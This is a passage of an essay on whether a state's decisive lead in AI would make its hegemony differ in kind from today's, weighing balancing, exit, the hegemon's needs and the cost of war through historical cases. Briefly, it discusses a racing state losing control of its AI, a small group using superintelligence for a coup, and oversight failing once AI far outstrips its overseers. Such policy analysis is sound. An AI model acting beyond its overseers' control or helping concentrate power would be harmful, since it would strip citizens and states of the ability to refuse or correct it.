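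But that country would not necessarily have a say in the rules. If every participant had to sign a change, small states would have a veto, but any one government could block an urgent fix. If only the main chipmaking states had to sign, most of the world would depend on several powers instead of one. That would still be an improvement, because the powers would sometimes disagree and a weaker state could appeal to one against another.

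### A shared project

States could go further and develop the most advanced AI together. Aarne and Petrie list a single international project as one option, and Rendall and colleagues note that some proposals follow the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. The main difficulty is that a partner with all the factories on its own soil can shut the others out, as the United States shut Britain out of its atomic bomb project in 1946.

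Urenco, a company that enriches uranium, is a better precedent. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up under a 1970 treaty, with plants in all three countries and a committee of the three governments that decides unanimously. Any of them could seize the plant on its own soil, but none could take over the whole business. An AI project on this pattern would spread its data centres among the members and give each a copy of every model. A member that the others shut out would keep the copies it had, but it would fall behind within months unless it also had enough chips to continue developing them. Keeping more copies would also give spies more places to steal one.

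Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for governments to prohibit the technology because nobody knows how to control it. If the ban held, there would be no AI hegemon to bind. But it would need the same inspections as the other agreements, and it would fail in the same way if nobody could stop one state from cheating.

### The leader's own citizens

Whether such agreements are possible depends partly on how much a state would gain by winning the AI race alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it would gain much less than it expects, because a race might start a war, the winner might lose control of its own AI, and the United States could lose its democracy even if it won.

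This last argument uses the assumption that motivates the race. If superintelligence could defeat the armies of great powers, the few people who controlled it, whether in a company, a project team or the security services, would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country and could carry out a coup far more easily than anyone can now. A race would make this more likely, because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret, giving voters and legislators little chance to decide who commands it. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people. Aarne and Petrie similarly observe that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country.

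Governments have long had weapons that could crush their own citizens, and many have remained democracies, partly because they need people to use the weapons. In August 1991 Soviet special forces did not storm the Russian parliament as the leaders of a coup wanted, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024 the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers acted slowly or held back, and the legislators who got inside voted within hours to end martial law. An army of obedient machines would carry out such orders. Katzke and Futerman therefore want AI systems to put constitutional principles above their operators' orders, as a good soldier does, but they doubt that a government in a race would take the time to arrange this.

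Their argument does not prove that democracy would fall. Several companies and agencies might hold comparable systems and restrain one another, and a legislature that acted early could require more than one person's approval for dangerous uses. But these safeguards have to exist before anyone needs them. In September 2026, as reporters and AI executives discussed controls on AI, President Trump said the only one it needed was a strong, smart president, which a theorist of domination would call a proposal to rely on one man's character (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026, reports the remark).

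The domestic danger also changes the calculation between states. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative game, the United States and China each get 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. That threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. A president who expected to rule without opposition after winning might put the value well above 10, while the citizens would put it far lower. Agreement between governments is therefore harder if the people who decide whether to race would also control the result.

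Katzke and Futerman's argument weakens other countries' hope that democracy will restrain an AI hegemon. Congress, the courts and public opinion all helped Denmark in 2026, and Quester credited American democracy with the country's restraint during its atomic monopoly. Ikenberry's account of the post-war order also relies on allies being able to observe and lobby the American government. If control of AI freed a president from accountability to his own citizens, allies would lose these protections too.

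American law leaves gaps in Congress's oversight of military and secret operations. Patell and Guest point to a 2014 bill, never passed, that would have made presidents consult Congress before any significant armed conflict, defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end in a day, so the bill might not have covered it. For secret operations, current law lets the president inform only eight leaders of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, and in some cases report after the event. Congress could close these gaps now without any foreign agreement, and doing so would be one of the easier ways to reassure other states.

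Even a healthy democracy might not protect foreigners, as the colonial wars showed. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

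## Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

If neither treaties nor American voters can reliably restrain an AI hegemon, its defenders have to show that other countries could live with it unrestrained. The existing-order reply tries to do this in four steps:

1. Weaker states already live under the domination of a hegemon.
2. Their position is tolerable.
3. AI hegemony would be like present hegemony in whatever makes the present kind tolerable.
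4. Therefore AI hegemony would be tolerable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but saying only that AI would bring more of the same leaves premise 3 unstated. "Tolerable" in premise 2 is also ambiguous. If it means only that weaker states put up with what they cannot change, they would certainly tolerate an AI hegemon, but their tolerance would not justify its domination.

Long acceptance is weak evidence that an arrangement is harmless. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson 1962), a sociology paper, describes an unpopular girl with strict values who badly wants to date. A young man who could date other girls presses her to go further than she wants. She can lose interest in dating, which reduces his power over her, or she can change her values until meeting his demands no longer hurts, which Emerson calls cost reduction. Changing her values makes her more comfortable but leaves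 her just as exposed to his next demand. Havel's greengrocer is in a similar position once he gets used to the slogan in his window.

Still, Carney credited American hegemony with real benefits, so we can grant premises 1 and 2 for the sake of argument. The argument then depends on premise 3, which is easy to defend if the hegemon's decency makes its power tolerable, but doubtful if the four checks do. Decency may explain most of the quiet years between the United States and Denmark, but it does not explain why Trump backed down in January 2026.

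### The cases against the four checks

In the table, a check held if it helped a weaker state refuse or reduce a demand. It failed if the state had it but could not or did not make it work, and it was absent if the state never had it. The last row is a projection.

| Weaker side | Balancing | Exit | The hegemon's needs | The cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark over Greenland, 2026 | Held | Absent | Held | Unclear |
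| Turkey (2003) and Spain (2026) over bases | Held in part for Spain | Held in part for Spain | Held | Untested |
| Allies that lost two AI models, June 2026 | Failed | Held in part | Failed | Absent |
| Soviet Union during the atomic monopoly | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| African and Asian states, 1870–1914 | Failed, except in Ethiopia | Failed, except in Ethiopia | Held in part | Failed, except in Ethiopia |
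| Iran, 2026 | Failed | Failed | Absent | Held in part |
| Everyone else, if one economy outgrows the world | Would fail | Would hold in part | Would fade | Would hold for some nuclear states |

Some of these marks depend on disputed evidence. Nobody knows whether the tripwire force in Greenland deterred anything. The Soviet Union gets credit for balancing because it armed itself, and for exit because it hardly depended on American trade and could turn down Marshall Plan aid in 1947. The marks may also be circular, since people tend to credit a check when the weaker state came out well.

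Where at least two checks held, even partly, the weaker state usually kept what it cared about most. Denmark kept Greenland, Turkey and Spain kept control of their bases, and Ethiopia kept its independence in 1896. No single check accounted for all of these outcomes. Denmark had no other protector but had European partners, while Iran got little help from anyone but could close a strait. Where at most one check held, and only partly, the weaker side did much worse. Britain pleaded in June 2026 and got nothing, most African rulers lost their states, and Iran's government survived, but its leader was dead and its ports were blockaded.

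The cases differ most in what the hegemon wanted. The checks protected territory better than money, as the European tariff deal of July 2025 showed. They also protected a state's right to stay out of a war better than its power to stop one. They were nearly useless against the order of June 2026, because it contained no demand that allies could refuse.

### How the checks stand in for one another

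Emerson's central claim is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which he writes as P_AB = D_BA. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

Peter Blau's *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964) uses this idea to list four ways a person who needs something from someone more powerful can avoid having to obey. He can offer something the other wants in return, get what he needs elsewhere, take it by force (alone or in a coalition), or learn to do without. If he can do none of these, he has to comply. Blau was writing about employees, colleagues and neighbours, but his alternatives closely resemble the checks between states. A state that has something to offer relies on the hegemon's needs. One that can turn elsewhere or do without has exit, and one that can fight or join a coalition relies on balancing and the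 cost of war.

The checks work in two ways. Balancing, the hegemon's needs and the cost of war all make it expensive for the hegemon to punish a refusal, so they protect a weaker state against small demands that are not worth the trouble. Exit reduces what the weaker state loses if the hegemon does punish it, so it protects against large demands. Suppose a demand would gain the hegemon *x* and cost the weaker state the same amount. Let *F* be what punishing a refusal would cost the hegemon, and *L* what the punishment would cost the weaker state. The hegemon can then enforce the demand only if *F* < *x* < *L*. With invented figures:

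| Situation | *F* | *L* | Demands the hegemon can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four checks work | 6 | 8 | Between 6 and 8 |
| The weaker state loses its other partners | 6 | 20 | Between 6 and 20 |
| The hegemon also stops needing its help | 2 | 20 | Between 2 and 20 |
| No check is left | 0 | Everything it has | Any |

As each check weakens, the hegemon can enforce more demands, which is a difference of degree. When no checks are left, the weaker state cannot refuse any demand. This is a threshold difference in Adler's sense, because the hegemon's growing lead explains why the weaker state loses a property, the power to refuse.

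A state whose refusal would barely harm the hegemon is hardly better off than one whose refusal would not harm it at all. Most of the practical loss comes earlier, when the state can no longer refuse demands that matter to it, such as giving up territory or changing its laws. It loses the ability to refuse different demands at different points, and by July 2025 Europe could already no longer refuse a 15% tariff.

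The last check also matters because a state can use one check to rebuild the others. Menelik used competing arms suppliers to build an army that could defeat Italy. North Korea used the artillery that threatened Seoul to protect itself while it built nuclear weapons. A state with no check left can recover only if the hegemon allows it or grows weaker.

Blau himself gives a reason to doubt that the line is sharp. He thought that force differs "only in degree" from the power of someone who supplies what others need, because people can choose even death over obedience. A state can likewise refuse an ultimatum and be destroyed. The threshold argument therefore has to be about whether a state could refuse and survive. This makes the line less precise but doesn't remove it, because losing a market is different from losing the country.

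A decisive lead in AI would also be unusual because it would weaken all the checks at once. Earlier inventions removed some and left others. Machine guns let small European armies win battles but could not be used to govern the countries those armies conquered, and atomic bombers still needed British runways. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a similar pattern when a superintelligent AI has authority over people. Central banks are often hard to understand, but legislators can still question them and replace their leaders, so one weak safeguard does not ruin the rest. If an institution were far more capable than its overseers, the safeguards would fail together, because they all depend on someone being able to judge its work. Rost calls this the loss of a background condition, which he distinguishes from each safeguard becoming harder to maintain.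 He does not claim that there is a sharp threshold, and places the change where the overseers' judgment becomes too poor to sustain the safeguards.

No hegemonic state can do everything for itself. AI that could replace foreign workers, bases and suppliers, and also defend against foreign missiles, would remove that limit.

The cases give this argument moderate support. Ethiopia resisted Italy while it could buy arms and lost after its suppliers stopped selling. The allies' helplessness in June 2026 also fits the argument. But India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite strong American pressure, when no coalition was balancing against the United States, so other checks can preserve a state's power to refuse after balancing has ended.

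Other evidence counts against it. Europe had several checks in July 2025 and gave way without using them, so having the power to refuse does not ensure that a state will. Colonial peoples kept one check, the ruler's need for their labour, but it did little to protect the Herero. This suggests that losing most of the checks can be nearly as bad as losing all of them. American restraint in the early 1950s is also hard to explain by checks alone. No case involves a state that kept its own government while facing a hegemon with no checks, so the argument's conclusion about that situation is conjecture.

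### Objections and replies

Some countries never had these checks, so an AI hegemon could not take them away. According to a New York Times headline cited in Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad*, an American blockade had brought Cuba close to collapse. Liechtenstein, by contrast, has had no army since 1868, and its people live very well. Neither country could do much to stop a hegemon that wanted something from it.

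This is correct about what such countries can do alone, but they also benefit from other countries' checks on the hegemon. Greenland, for example, owed much of its protection to the rest of Europe, and would lose it if the hegemon no longer needed Europe. For a country with no such protection even now, AI hegemony would probably differ only in degree. But the usual examples in the existing-order reply are Canada, Germany and Japan, which do have checks to lose.

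*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about one person or a small group controlling artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that a hegemon that needs nothing has no reason to exploit anyone. Russian nobles squeezed their serfs for income, and King Leopold II's agents brutalised the Congo for rubber. A ruler whose machines produced everything would gain nothing from such cruelty and could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing. The essay also argues that secure power would improve most rulers, because their bad behaviour comes from competition and fear. It puts the chance of good or very good results at 90 to 99%, and the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10%.

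The point about labour is sound, and a weaker state might well be safer from forced work or tribute under an AI hegemon. But the essay also mentions Native Americans, whom settlers drove out for their land, and an AI hegemon could still want land and minerals.

A hegemon that wanted nothing from other countries might still fear them, and so have a reason to intervene. David Matolcsi's *Pause at least after unipolarity* uses the example of Eritrea. If a small state could one day build terrible biological weapons, Matolcsi expects the leading powers would rather monitor and disarm it than live with the danger. He hopes they would do this by agreement and respect its sovereignty in other matters.

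A hegemon that needed nothing from other states would also lose a reason to care what happened in them. It might let a famine or a civil war continue because stopping it was nobody's priority, whereas a government that depends on foreign factories notices when they close. The essay's optimism concerns an individual with centuries to reflect, but states change their leaders, and a new leader could discard whatever the last one had learned.

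The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that an AI system ruling over people would dominate them even if it never wanted to hurt them, as long as it could do so whenever it wanted. His argument answers a version of the common claim that it makes little difference whether a kind hegemon could behave badly if it never does. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that even a kind owner's pet runs free only as long as its owner likes. On his view, only a machine that was unable to act against our interests would leave us free.

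Sparrow is not writing about states, and the comparison with pets is imperfect. Unlike a pet, a country under a hegemon might still hold elections and run its own courts. But his argument is stronger for states in another way, because governments change.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Under present hegemony, weaker states pass it only in part. Danish officials had to wait for a good moment to show Trump a treaty, but Carney could criticise great powers in front of the world's press and expect his country to survive. A prime minister whose country could not refuse any demand would have more reason to keep quiet. People who care only about welfare may still prefer a rich, dependent country to a poor, independent one. Sparrow identifies what the dependent country has lost but does not prove that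 the loss outweighs every gain.

Another objection is that the change would be gradual, which would give weaker states time to reverse it. *Will there be an AI hegemon* argues that an actor becomes a hegemon only if its power starts to sustain itself before those it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. A ten-year transition to superintelligence would be much less likely to produce one. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that the United States or China will get a lead large enough for hegemony. Emerson's theory also supports the objection, because he thought that unequal relations are unstable. The stronger side uses its advantage, and the weaker side responds by wanting less from it, finding other suppliers or forming a coalition.

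Slow change does make decisive superiority less likely, and if it never arrives, present hegemony may continue much as before. But slow change can still reach a threshold, as when water warms for an hour and then boils. Each of Emerson's responses also requires something the weaker side could lose, such as another supplier. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to start bargaining now. The United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, and they could threaten to side with China if it denied them the best AI. According to the essay, this leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Countries can reverse a gradual change only while they still have something to withhold, and gradual losses give them little reason to act on any particular day.

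Critics of American power may reject the comparison with the present order because they already find that order intolerable. Nonzero questions whether an extraterrestrial who had watched the Earth for fifty years would obviously pick China as the country it least wanted to have planet-wide hegemony. On this view, one can condemn AI hegemony without showing that it differs in kind from the present order.

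That is a consistent position, but it rejects premise 2, so it defeats the existing-order reply instead of supporting it. Its practical weakness is that someone who thinks every hegemony is equally intolerable has no reason to defend the remaining checks, although Denmark would be worse off without them. A critic can condemn the present order and still think losing the last power to refuse would be worse.

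### Independence for nuclear states only

AI superiority may not affect all states in the same way. If AI gave the United States every other advantage but could not remove other states' second-strike capability, states able to destroy American cities would keep their independence while the rest lost theirs. The nine nuclear states have almost half of the world's people, mainly because China and India are among them. But the forces of India, Pakistan and Israel are not aimed at the United States, and the other states that might deter it have only about a fifth.

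For states that could retaliate, AI hegemony would differ from today's hegemony in degree, because they could still refuse to surrender territory or change their governments. It could differ in kind for states that could not retaliate, including Canada, Germany and Japan. These three are the best examples of states living under tolerable hegemony, and they would be among those with the most to lose.

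Independent nuclear states might still help other countries by giving them an alternative to the leader in AI, but only if their own technology were good enough to replace the leader's. China could be impossible to conquer and yet so far behind in AI that it had little to sell to Germany. Washington also would not need German help against a China that could defend itself but no longer overtake the United States.

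The mixed outcome might not last. Matolcsi expects the leading power or coalition to eventually establish something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, because he thinks the alternative is endless hostility between states with ever more dangerous weapons. He would offer nuclear powers a deal to disarm. They could demand large concessions, but once they had disarmed, they would depend on the same promises as everyone else. Non-nuclear states would therefore have good reason to try to be included in the deal before the nuclear states signed it.

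### Why permanence may matter as much as strength

A weaker state can sometimes wait out a very strong hegemon, as the Soviet Union waited out the American atomic monopoly. Waiting does not help a state that the hegemon destroys in the meantime, as happened to the Herero, but for most states a temporary lead is much less threatening than a permanent one.

Matolcsi makes a similar distinction when he compares his prediction with the position of the United States in 2000. America was then far stronger than any other country, but it could not easily have used force against nuclear-armed China, and its lead shrank a great deal over the next 26 years. He expects a stronger and more stable dominance that could last for centuries.

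The longer the dominance lasts, the less anyone should rely on the hegemon's character. Suppose a decent hegemon has a 5% chance in each decade of becoming a cruel one, perhaps after a change of leader. The chance that it stays decent is 86% over thirty years, 60% over a century, and 21% over three centuries. Under present hegemony, a bad period can end because the hegemon's lead shrinks or other countries resist. If the dominance is permanent and nobody else can check the hegemon, a bad period ends only if the hegemon changes its mind.

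The argument that secure power improves rulers implies that this risk falls over time. If it started at 5% per decade and halved every decade, the chance that the hegemon never became cruel would never fall below about 90%, however long its rule lasted. So it matters a great deal whether the risk falls or stays constant. It might fall for one ruler who lived for centuries and never had to compete again. It is less likely to fall for a state that chooses a new leader every few years, because each new leader brings back some of the original risk.

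Rost thinks political theory has no good account of permanent inequality on this scale. Pettit would remedy domination by giving the weaker party a way to contest what the stronger one does. Rost asks what contesting could mean if one side will always be far more capable, and concludes that better institutions alone would not solve the problem.

Some people want dominance to be permanent. Matolcsi thinks a stable monopoly on force would at least remove the excuse for racing towards superintelligence and give humanity time to decide how far to go. He would much prefer a coalition to reach this position by agreement. A coalition would also be better for weaker states if they had a vote that the leading members could not take away, because they could then refuse some things as members.
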